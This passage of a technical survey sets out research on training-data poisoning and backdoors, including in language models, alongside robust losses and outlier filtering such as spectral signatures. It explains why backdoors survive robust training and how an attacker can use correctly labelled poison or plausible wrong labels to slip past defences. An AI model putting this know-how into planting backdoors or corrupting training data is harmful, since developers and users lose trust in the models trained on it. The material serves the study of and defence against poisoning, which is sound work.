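The first term is the harm to clean examples and the second is the remaining error on poisoned ones. The minimum is at

w = 2εα / ((1 − ε)s² + εα²)

The trigger adds αw to an example's score, and turns −1 into a positive number when εα² is greater than (1 − ε)s². With ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and α = 1, the result depends entirely on how much x₂ varies in clean data:

| Clean variance s² | Amount the trigger adds | Score of a triggered −1 example |
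|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000032 | −1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.23 | +0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | +1 |

The clean loss rises by less than one millionth in the second row and not at all in the third, where the backdoor works no matter how small ε is.

The theorem for robust gradient descent limits the distance between the learned parameters and the right ones, which would also limit the effect of a trigger. But it holds only if the contaminated fraction of the data is at most about the square of the ratio of the smallest curvature to the largest. In the second row, the curvature along x₂ is 10⁻⁶, so if the largest curvature is 1, the limit is about 10⁻¹². This attack contaminates a fraction more than a million times larger. SEVER is unlikely to help either, because the poisoned examples add only about 10⁻⁶ to the variance of the gradients along x₂. With noisy real data, the gradients vary far more in other directions,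 which SEVER would examine first.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyze a fuller version in which training adjusts all the weights and the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. The clean data comes from two normal distributions, one for each class. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples from one class and flips their labels. For squared loss, they prove that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where the clean data varies least.

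They also prove that clean accuracy improves as the attacker strengthens the trigger in the training data. A strongly marked example is easy to tell apart from clean ones, so fitting it distorts the rest of the model less. With a test trigger of fixed size, the attack's success first rises as the training trigger gets stronger, then falls. Up to that peak, a stronger training trigger improves both the backdoor and clean accuracy. The same patterns appeared when Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on two classes of small photographs with 5% poisoned data.

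### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a general condition for this kind of attack. They consider a family of classifiers that includes one with no errors on clean data. The family's memorization capacity is the number of separate sets of inputs outside the clean data that it can label arbitrarily without changing the labels of clean inputs. The linear example has this capacity when s² is exactly 0, because the weight on x₂ then has no effect on clean data.

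Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack on a learner that minimizes training error is possible if and only if the family can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs in this way. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs, trained on clean data that occupies only 1,000 dimensions, has a capacity of at least 3,096. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the clean data.

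The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the flexibility of the classifiers and the desired attack success rate, not on how much clean data the learner has. As the clean data grows, ε and the permitted error σ√ε can therefore both shrink toward zero while the backdoor works as well as before.

The theorem assumes that some classifier fits all the training data perfectly and that training finds it. A language model does not predict its pretraining text perfectly, so although the theorem explains why backdoors are possible, it cannot predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

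Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which restricting the model exposes the attack. If a linear learner limits the length of its weight vector, and the trigger is smaller than the gap between the classes and the decision boundary, then with enough data no permitted classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples with a safe margin, and this failure reveals the poison. However, a foundation model needs much of its capacity to learn correct facts that appear only a few times.

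### Clean data with heavy tails

The second weakness of the proofs appears even without a trigger and involves heavy-tailed data, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, argue that heavy tails help explain how poison affects a language model's performance on ordinary text.

Halder and colleagues trained models patterned on OLMo, an open family of language models, from scratch. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens, mostly clean web text. Each poisoned document was a short chat in which the user's message contained an unusual character ten times. The assistant's answer was random text in one set of runs and a French translation of an English document in the other. They mixed in enough of these chats to make up a chosen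 share ε of the tokens, then compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way.

They measured the relative increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text. For small increases this is nearly the same as the increase in loss. It approximately followed

increase ≈ C·εᵃ

where the power a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training and from one model size to another. The runs used more poison than a typical backdoor attack, and Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success, so the results concern only the damage to ordinary performance.

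A non-integer power is surprising because, with a smooth training objective, the damage grows as the square of the poisoned fraction. Suppose the clean loss is (θ − 10)²/2 and a fraction ε of the data has the value 1,000 instead of 10. Training then settles at θ = 10 + 990ε, and the clean loss rises by (990ε)²/2, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if the losses can be written as power series and the clean loss curves upward in every direction at its optimum. A little poison moves the optimum by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, the damage grows with the square of that movement.

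A real training run may stop before the clean loss reaches its minimum, in which case the damage also includes a term proportional to ε. Both ε and ε² are integer powers, but over a limited range of poison rates their sum can look like a single power between 1 and 2. A fitted non-integer power is therefore not conclusive evidence of a different mechanism.

### The cost of a cutoff

Halder and colleagues propose a mechanism that combines heavy tails with a cutoff that depends on the amount of poison. Suppose the clean data consists of positive numbers and, for some q greater than 1, the share of values above u is u^(−q) whenever u is at least 1. A smaller q means heavier tails. To limit the influence of extreme values, the learner reduces anything above the cutoff τ to τ before estimating the mean.

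This lowers the clean mean by the area under the tail beyond τ:

∫ u^(−q) du from τ to ∞ = τ^(−(q−1)) / (q − 1)

The attacker's values can be at most τ in size, so they shift the mean by about ετ. A higher cutoff preserves more of the clean data but gives the poison more influence. If the two errors add up, the total is

τ^(−(q−1)) / (q − 1) + ετ

Setting the derivative to zero gives −τ^(−q) + ε = 0, so the best cutoff is τ = ε^(−1/q). At that cutoff, the total error is q/(q − 1) times ε^(1−1/q). The excess risk, which is the additional loss on clean data, is proportional to the square of this error and therefore to

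ε^(2−2/q)

For q = 2 the power is 1, and for q = 4 it is 1.5. As the tails become lighter and q grows, the power approaches the smooth value of 2.

At the best cutoff, the share of clean values above τ is τ^(−q), which equals ε, so the learner lowers about as many clean values as there are bad ones. With q = 2 and ε = 0.01, the cutoff is 10 and affects 1% of the clean values. Those values contribute a tenth of the clean mean, and the cutoff removes half of that contribution.

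The best cutoff also depends on how heavy the tails are, which the learner does not know. With ε = 0.0001, the best cutoff is 10 for q = 4 and 100 for q = 2. If a learner uses 10 when q is 2, the squared error is about 0.01 instead of 0.0004, and nearly all of it comes from the cutoff reducing values in the good data.

A better estimator would not avoid this trade-off. Before squaring, the errors are of order √ε for q = 2 and ε^(3/4) for q = 4, the same powers of ε as the unavoidable errors when the good data have bounded variance and bounded fourth moments, respectively.

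### When dimension grows with the data

The calculation so far assumes the learner has plenty of examples for each quantity it estimates. Halder and colleagues also solve a model with P parameters and D examples in which each example carries information about only one parameter. If P and D grow in proportion, each parameter has only a few examples, however large the dataset.

Poison then acts differently. It misses most parameters entirely, but where it lands there is too little clean data to outweigh it. A fraction of the parameters proportional to ε is off by an amount of order τ, which contributes ετ² to the excess risk. The cutoff itself causes an error wherever a parameter has a clean example beyond τ, which happens with a probability of order τ^(−q). Apart from constants, the excess risk is

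τ^(−q) + ετ²

The best cutoff is now of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the excess risk is of order ε^(q/(q+2)). The table shows how much a 100-fold reduction in poison lowers the excess risk in each case.

| Tails | Power with ample data | Reduction in risk | Power when dimension grows with data | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 1 | 100 times | 1/2 | 10 times |
| q = 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 times | 2/3 | about 22 times |

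In simulations of this model, Halder and colleagues found both powers for values of q from 1.5 to 4. With q = 2, the fitted power moved from 1 to 1/2 as they reduced the number of examples per parameter. For very heavy tails (q below about 1.24), the order reverses, and the power is larger when dimension grows with the data.

The proofs apply to this simplified model, and its link to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as the cutoff. Training is fast in directions where the loss curves strongly and slow where it is nearly flat. Longer training recovers more of the clean signal in the flat directions but also increases the poison's effect there. If enough directions are nearly flat, balancing the two effects gives a non-integer power.

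Halder and colleagues found some evidence for the assumption about flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters, where the distribution of curvatures near zero looked like a power law. Their explanation also assumes that training ends near the point where the clean and poison effects balance, which they could not check. They expect the ample-data law to fail when ε is very small, so it should not be extended from their runs to an attack with 250 documents.

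### Rare truths and rare lies

A rule more selective than a cutoff would remove only the incorrect extreme values, but the data may not contain enough information to identify them.

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus warn that a little-known drug is dangerous with grapefruit juice, and no other document mentions the drug. The warning could be true, or a competitor of the manufacturer could have planted exactly the same documents to spread a false warning. Any rule that uses only the data must treat the two cases alike. If it keeps the documents, the model learns a falsehood in the second case, and if it removes them, the model loses a true warning in the first. A rule that chooses at random is still wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

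Lai and colleagues construct two indistinguishable cases whose right answers differ only by a small shift in a mean. With triggers and rare data, the right answers in the two cases are opposites, even though the documents involved make up a tiny share of the corpus.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the problem also arises with images. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and kept the "cat" labels, so every poisoned example was still a plausible, correctly labeled picture of a cat. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else pushed the classifier toward "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to other ImageNet photographs could make a classifier trained on the original data label them "tennis ball".

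Many real attacks are easier to detect, because the poison differs from clean data in some measurable way. But a defense that relies on such a difference is making an assumption about the attack or the data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify several of these assumptions and how each can fail:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features | The attacker designs the poison to blend in |
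| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can plant | Some correct and useful features are rare |

The last assumption can support a guarantee against every attack up to a given size. It also limits the use of rare data most directly, because the model cannot rely on any fact that appears in fewer documents than the attacker could have written. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the feature whose effect on the model grows fastest as examples of it are added. If a natural feature has a stronger effect, their method removes correct examples rather than poisoned ones.

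A learning method that skips the filtering step has the same problem. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, a method for learning a classifier that resists backdoors can also be used to filter the training data, and vice versa. Both results require knowing which changes to an input leave its correct label the same. For example, a photograph of a horse should still be labeled "horse" after a small mark is added in the corner. With that knowledge, the learner can train on each example after applying the permitted change that raises the loss most. If it cannot reach a low loss, the training set may contain poison. In a test on handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that this worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

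To tell whether the drug warning is true, a developer would need outside information that would be different if the warning were false. The developer could check the claim against a medical reference, or find out whether the 250 documents came from many independent authors or from one account created last month. Limiting how many documents any one source can contribute would also help, because an attacker would then need more sources.

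A small random sample of trusted data would be much less useful. If a kind of example makes up 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ of the good data, a developer would need about 625,000 trusted examples to expect to see it once, so its absence from a smaller sample is weak evidence that it is poison.

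## Experiments with mislabeled data and bounded losses

The copies of a planted falsehood are consistent with one another, so a rule based only on the data cannot distinguish them from a rare truth. A learner is more likely to overcome random labeling mistakes, because they contradict one another. For the simplest kind of random mistake, some loss functions provably cancel the effect of the noise on average.

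### The symmetry condition

In a classification task with k classes, uniform noise at rate η leaves a label correct with probability 1 − η and otherwise changes it to one of the k − 1 wrong labels, all equally likely. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its sum over all k possible labels is the same constant C for every input and every model prediction.

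Let ℓ be the loss on the correct label. The losses on the wrong labels then add up to C − ℓ, so a random wrong label costs (C − ℓ)/(k − 1) on average. The expected loss under noise is

(1 − η)·ℓ + η·(C − ℓ)/(k − 1) = ηC/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))·ℓ

The first term on the right is the same for every classifier. The second is the clean loss times a number that is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k, so below that noise rate, the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. With 10 classes, this holds for any noise rate below 90%.

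Noise still makes good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. With 10 classes and 60% noise, ℓ is multiplied by 1/3, so every difference in loss is a third of what it would be with clean labels. This triples Ghosh and colleagues' bound on the error due to limited data.

Absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the label vector, which has a 1 for the labeled class and 0s elsewhere. The total is 2 − 2p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the label. Summed over all k possible labels, the loss is always 2k − 2 because the probabilities sum to 1, so absolute error is symmetric.

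The sum of cross-entropy over all possible labels depends on the prediction. With two classes, it is 1.39 for a prediction of 50% each and 4.62 for a prediction of 99% and 1%. Label noise therefore adds a penalty for confident predictions. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) states that, with unlimited data, a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy leads the model to reproduce the noisy label distribution. With 10 classes and 40% uniform noise, the best prediction under cross-entropy gives the correct class 60% and each of the others 4.4%, while the best prediction under absolute error gives the correct class 100%.

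Both predictions rank the correct class first, so in theory cross-entropy should classify just as well as absolute error. In practice, a large network that trains on a limited dataset many times memorizes individual wrong labels. The symmetry theorem does not rule this out, because a network that fits every noisy label perfectly has zero absolute error on its training data. If absolute error helps such a network, it does so by changing what the network learns early in training and how fast.

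The theorem needs further conditions when the noise is not uniform. If the noise rate varies between inputs, some classifier must have zero clean loss, and the rate must stay below (k − 1)/k at every input. If the wrong labels depend on the true class, each wrong label must also be rarer than the correct label within that class.

### Slow learning and generalized cross-entropy

The loss 1 − p_y is half the absolute error. Its gradient with respect to the logits equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. The length of this gradient is at most √2·p_y·(1 − p_y), which peaks at about 0.35 when p_y is one half and falls to zero as p_y approaches 0 or 1. In classical terms, the loss is redescending, which means that a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence.

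At the start of training, however, a classifier with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 1%, so the gradient from a correctly labeled example is about a hundredth as large under absolute error as under cross-entropy. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with absolute error on clean CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. The researchers used Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients and so largely compensates when all of them shrink together, but it cannot correct for absolute error giving difficult examples too little weight.

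Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability of the given label and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. Its gradient is p^q times the cross-entropy gradient, so p^q acts as a weight on each example:

| q | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
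| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 1 (absolute error) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 in most experiments, which caps the loss at 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The loss is not quite symmetric, because with 10 classes its sum over the labels varies between 11.4 and 12.9. They prove a bound on how much this asymmetry can raise the clean loss under uniform noise, and show that the bound shrinks to zero as q approaches 1.

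The number of possible labels matters more for language models. At the start of pretraining, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00001, which results in a weight of 0.0003 at q = 0.7. Such a loss suits fine-tuning better, because the model already gives most correct tokens a much higher probability.

### Uniform and systematic noise in image classifiers

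The early experiments used small networks and artificial noise. Ghosh and colleagues trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and replaced 60% of the labels at random. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with absolute error. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of small photographs, accuracy without noise was 78.1% with both losses. At 60% noise, it fell to 30.8% with cross-entropy and 53.3% with absolute error.

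Zhang and Sabuncu used a larger network, ResNet-34, and compared uniform noise with systematic noise. For systematic noise on CIFAR-10, they relabeled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses at a fixed rate, and swapped cats and dogs. On CIFAR-100, they moved labels to the next class in a fixed cycle. They also tested a truncated version of their loss, which ignores any example whose label has a probability below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that each network classified correctly.

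| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Generalized cross-entropy | Truncated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 53.8 | 38.6 | 64.1 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% systematic | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% systematic | 42.7 | 8.2 | 47.2 | 47.7 |

Generalized cross-entropy helps greatly under uniform noise, but on CIFAR-10 with 40% systematic noise it does worse than cross-entropy. This may be because it reduces the weight of wrong labels much less when the noise is systematic. If a model has learned how often each label occurs for a class, then under 40% uniform noise it gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and each wrong label 0.044. At q = 0.7, a wrong label therefore gets only 16% of the weight of a correct one. If 40% of cats are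 instead labeled "dog", the wrong label has a probability of 0.4 and gets 75% of the weight of the correct one.

Knowing the pattern of labeling mistakes helps more. When Zhang and Sabuncu gave a cross-entropy learner the true rate at which each class was mislabeled as each other class, it reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.8% on CIFAR-100 under 40% systematic noise. With rates estimated from the data, it reached 83.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100, which was lower than plain cross-entropy.

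These figures come from the point in training with the best accuracy on held-out data, whose labels were also noisy. In a separate test, a smaller network continued training past its best point. After 100 passes over CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, its accuracy was 62.4% with cross-entropy, 64.8% with generalized cross-entropy and 79.1% with the truncated version. Generalized cross-entropy had not prevented the network from memorizing many of the wrong labels.

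### Trimming before the network memorizes

The truncated version resembles a trimmed loss, except that it drops examples below a fixed probability rather than a fixed share of the data. Both depend on good and bad examples having different losses. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* reports such a difference on CIFAR-10, both with 40% random labeling mistakes and with 40% systematic ones. The network's predictions agreed with the given labels more often for correctly labeled images than for mislabeled ones, especially in the first few passes through the data.

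The algorithm therefore uses losses from early in training to choose which examples to trim. For random label noise on CIFAR-10, it outperformed earlier methods without using examples known to be clean. Systematic mislabeling can also lower accuracy substantially, which leaves room for such a method to help. Giving 30% of the images in each class the label of one other class (labeling automobiles as airplanes, for example) lowered the accuracy of a WideResNet-16 network from over 90% to about 70%.

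The gap in loss between correctly labeled and mislabeled examples does not last. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BERT to classify questions with 40% systematic label noise. Correctly labeled examples had lower losses at first, but the losses of the two groups grew closer as BERT memorized the wrong labels. A loss cutoff that separates the groups after one pass through the data can therefore fail after five passes.

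Yuan and colleagues therefore vary the cutoff during training and ask a large language model to relabel the suspicious examples. Some of the new labels are also wrong, so the researchers train on these examples with reverse cross-entropy, a symmetric loss proportional to absolute error. Their system also includes two small classifiers and several rules for sorting the data, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence that the loss itself helps.

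### What newer losses change

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, look for symmetric losses that learn faster. They show that subtracting a loss's average over all labels makes any loss symmetric. For cross-entropy, the result is

−z_y + (z₁ + … + z_k)/k

where z₁, …, z_k are the logits and z_y is the logit of the given label. This is called the unhinged loss. It is linear, so every example pulls on the logits with the same force, however well the model has already learned it. Absolute error limits noise by weakening the pull of examples that the model gets wrong, whereas the unhinged loss keeps up the pull of those it gets right. Since it has no lower limit, Lemire Paquin and colleagues normalize the logits to stop them from growing forever. They also combine it with absolute error in a loss called α-MAE.

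Their comparison on CIFAR-100 shows the price of generalized cross-entropy when the labels are clean:

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% uniform noise | 40% systematic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 61.4 | 56.4 | 40.2 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 42.0 |

Generalized cross-entropy lowers performance on clean data by almost 16 points, and α-MAE lowers it by only about 3. The tuning may explain part of these drops, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose the settings for each loss at 80% uniform noise and reused them everywhere else. Under 40% systematic noise, none of the nine alternatives they tested beat cross-entropy.

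A different learning-rate schedule changed that result. With the rate held constant for 95% of training and then cut to a tenth, α-MAE reached 65.0% under 40% systematic noise and cross-entropy reached 49.1%. The choice of schedule mattered about as much as the choice of loss, so a ranking of losses from one training setup may not hold in another.

Results on real labeling mistakes were also mixed. On unreliably labeled web images in 50 categories, cross-entropy reached 61.2% accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 59.4%, and a symmetrized version of it 74.0%. On CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, α-MAE reached 59.4% and the other robust losses between 54.3% and 56.4%, but the comparison did not include cross-entropy.

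### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

Many language model tasks have no short list of possible labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures the damage from fine-tuning on wrong answers in three tasks, using GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). For sentiment classification, the experimenters swapped positive and negative labels. For question answering and English-to-French translation, they replaced the correct answer with one from another example.

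| Task and measure | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, F1 | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Question answering, F1 | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, BLEU | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
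| Translation, BLEU | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

F1 combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Llama-2's scores do not fall steadily as noise increases, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

With the two larger models, wrong labels do far more harm in sentiment classification than in translation. This is probably because every wrong label for a positive review is the same word, "negative". With two classes (k = 2) and 40% noise (η = 0.4), the factor 1 − ηk/(k − 1) is only 0.2. In translation, the wrong labels are unrelated French sentences with little in common, so their effects on the model partly cancel.

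The study's baseline is the same model fine-tuned on clean data. The study compares kinds of noise rather than remedies, and it tests no robust loss. It also reviews earlier work in which BERT withstood artificial label noise but performed substantially worse under realistic labeling mistakes that depended on the input.

In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) filter individual tokens in instruction data. They treat repetitive or uninformative tokens as a form of label noise, because standard fine-tuning in effect labels every token of an answer as worth learning. They score each token by how much its loss drops from a base model to a reference model that has had some fine-tuning, then train on the 60% of tokens with the largest drops.

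The method keeps tokens whose loss drops most during fine-tuning, whereas a trimmed loss would keep the tokens with the lowest losses. It therefore removes tokens that the base model already predicts perfectly, because their loss cannot drop further. It also removes tokens that remain unpredictable after fine-tuning.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 50,000 examples, training on all tokens averaged 49.9 across seven benchmarks, and training on a random 60% of tokens averaged 49.4. Pang and colleagues' filter averaged 52.0 with a fixed reference model and 53.0 when they updated the reference model during training. The strongest baseline, an existing filter that removes the same share of tokens from every example, averaged 51.5. Most of the improvement came from two benchmarks, on truthfulness and multilingual question answering, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,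 fell from 56.9 to 56.2. Pang and colleagues did not inject wrong answers or test a bounded loss, so their result is better evidence for selecting useful tokens than for resisting false ones.

### Labels written by language models

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) directly tests generalized cross-entropy on named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as people and places. The researchers had large language models annotate four datasets, then trained smaller text encoders, which label words rather than generate text, on these annotations. The annotations contained between 15% and 40% noise.

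Merdjanovska and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with generalized cross-entropy and with masks, which leave a word out of the loss when the trained model disagrees with its label and the model's confidence in its own prediction is below a threshold. One mask covers all such words, while others cover only a particular kind of suspected error, such as names the annotator may have missed. The table shows F1 scores for DistilBERT, the smaller of their two encoders, averaged over three sets of annotations per dataset.

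| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Mask for all errors | Best error-specific mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 63.5 |

Generalized cross-entropy made almost no difference. The best error-specific masks gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, but picking the best one for each dataset requires knowing which errors are common in it. A developer who always used the mask for missed names would gain about 1 point on three datasets and lose 0.2 on NoiseBench.

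The broad mask failed because most words in a text are not names. The model's typical confidence differs between correct "not a name" labels and correct name labels, so a single threshold removes too many good labels from one group and keeps bad ones in the other. A mask that used the true labels to remove every wrong one nearly matched training on clean data. Leaving words out therefore works when the learner knows which labels are wrong, but the model's confidence is only a rough guide.

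### Reinforcement learning with wrong answers

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward when its final answer matches the reference answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues study what happens when the reference answer is wrong in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). The training method subtracts the problem's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

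If no attempt matches the wrong answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues call such a label inactive. A label is active if the model sometimes produces the same wrong answer. If one of eight attempts does, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that attempt gets a score of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If four attempts match, each matching attempt gets only +1. The rule is bounded for a fixed number of attempts, but it gives the highest scores to the rarest rewarded answers, which is the opposite of what a redescending loss does.

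The main experiments used 800 problems and Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks before training. With 10% inactive labels, it reached 44.5. With 50% wrong labels, it reached 36.1 if they were inactive and 35.5 if they were active. With 90% active labels, it fell to 21.7, below its score before training.

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies at 50% noise, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same labels as the baseline:

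| Method | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Keep only examples with small losses | 18.1 | 36.6 |
| Keep random examples | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Penalize overconfidence | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Correct the labels during training | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Keeping the examples with small losses, a form of trimming, did far worse with active labels than choosing examples at random. In this setting, a small loss often means that all attempts at a problem succeeded or all failed, so the method keeps problems from which the model can learn little. The remedies did not include a bounded loss.

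The method that worked best replaces a reference answer with the model's own most common answer, but only if that answer has become more frequent over training and was also the most common in earlier rounds. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. The method relies on the model learning enough from the other problems to solve many of the mislabeled ones, so it should help less on problems the model usually gets wrong.

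### From random mistakes to chosen ones

Training data with a low overall noise rate can still have a very high rate on some inputs. If 0.1% of the training images carry a trigger and all of them have the attacker's label, the noise rate among triggered images is 100%. With 10 classes, the symmetry theorem for noise that varies between inputs requires a rate below 90% at every input, so it does not apply. The classifier with the lowest absolute error on this data gives the attacker's label to every triggered image.

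Generalized cross-entropy might delay such a backdoor. If the model initially assigns a poisoned example's label a probability of 1%, the example has a weight of 0.04 at q = 0.7. But poisoned examples with the same trigger and label reinforce one another. As they raise the probability to 50% and then 90%, the weight grows to 0.62 and then 0.93. Random label errors do not reinforce one another this way, so experiments with random noise cannot measure how long the delay would last. These experiments also test models on clean inputs, where a backdoor has little effect, and do not report an attack success rate.

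An attacker can also avoid labels that look wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues planted correctly labeled images of cats with hats, and a loss that down-weights surprising labels would give these images nearly full weight. If the attack needs wrong labels, the attacker can choose ones to which the model assigns a relatively high probability. Yang and colleagues created their active labels by taking wrong answers from the model during training. An attacker without access to that model could run a similar public one and plant the mistakes it makes most often.

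## Experiments with outlier removal against backdoors

A bounded loss weighs each example only by the probability the model assigns to its label. Outlier removal uses more information by treating each example as a point in a high-dimensional space and looking for a direction in which a small group lies far from the rest, as the filter algorithm for robust mean estimation does. The points can be a trained network's internal representations of the examples or the gradients of their losses.

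### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. A backdoored network uses the trigger to predict the attacker's label, so its later layers should amplify whatever sets triggered images apart. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, take the late-layer representations of all images with that label and subtract their mean.
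3. Find the direction in which they vary most, and score each image by the square of its component in that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

Suppose the clean and the poisoned representations each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and a fraction ε of the images with the label are poisoned. Tran and colleagues prove that if the two groups' means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, some cutoff separates the groups almost completely. The required distance is about 11σ when ε is 5% and about 24σ when it is 1%. It grows as poison gets rarer because a smaller poisoned group adds less to the overall variance.

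The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes. The researchers put a small mark on 250 or 500 images from one class and added them to the training set with the label of another class, the target. This is 5% or 10% of the target class, but only about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some runs.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after | Network trained on clean data |
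|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A filter can stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned image, since the 57 left in the first row were too few for the backdoor to work. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the method removes many good images. As specified, it removes 375 images from every class when 250 poisoned images are expected, so a class with no poison loses 7.5% of its images.

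The same filter failed on raw pixels, so the choice of space matters. Tran and colleagues also tried methods from robust optimization, the family that includes SEVER, and could not reliably detect the poisoned images with them. This fits the earlier calculation that a backdoor can lie well within the error these methods permit.

### SPECTRE and robust whitening

A class may vary most in a direction that does not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Two percent of the images are poisoned, and their representations resemble the clean ones except that their mean is 8 units away in the second direction. They raise the variance in that direction to about 2.25. The first direction still has by far the largest variance, so the spectral filter scores images along it and misses the poison.

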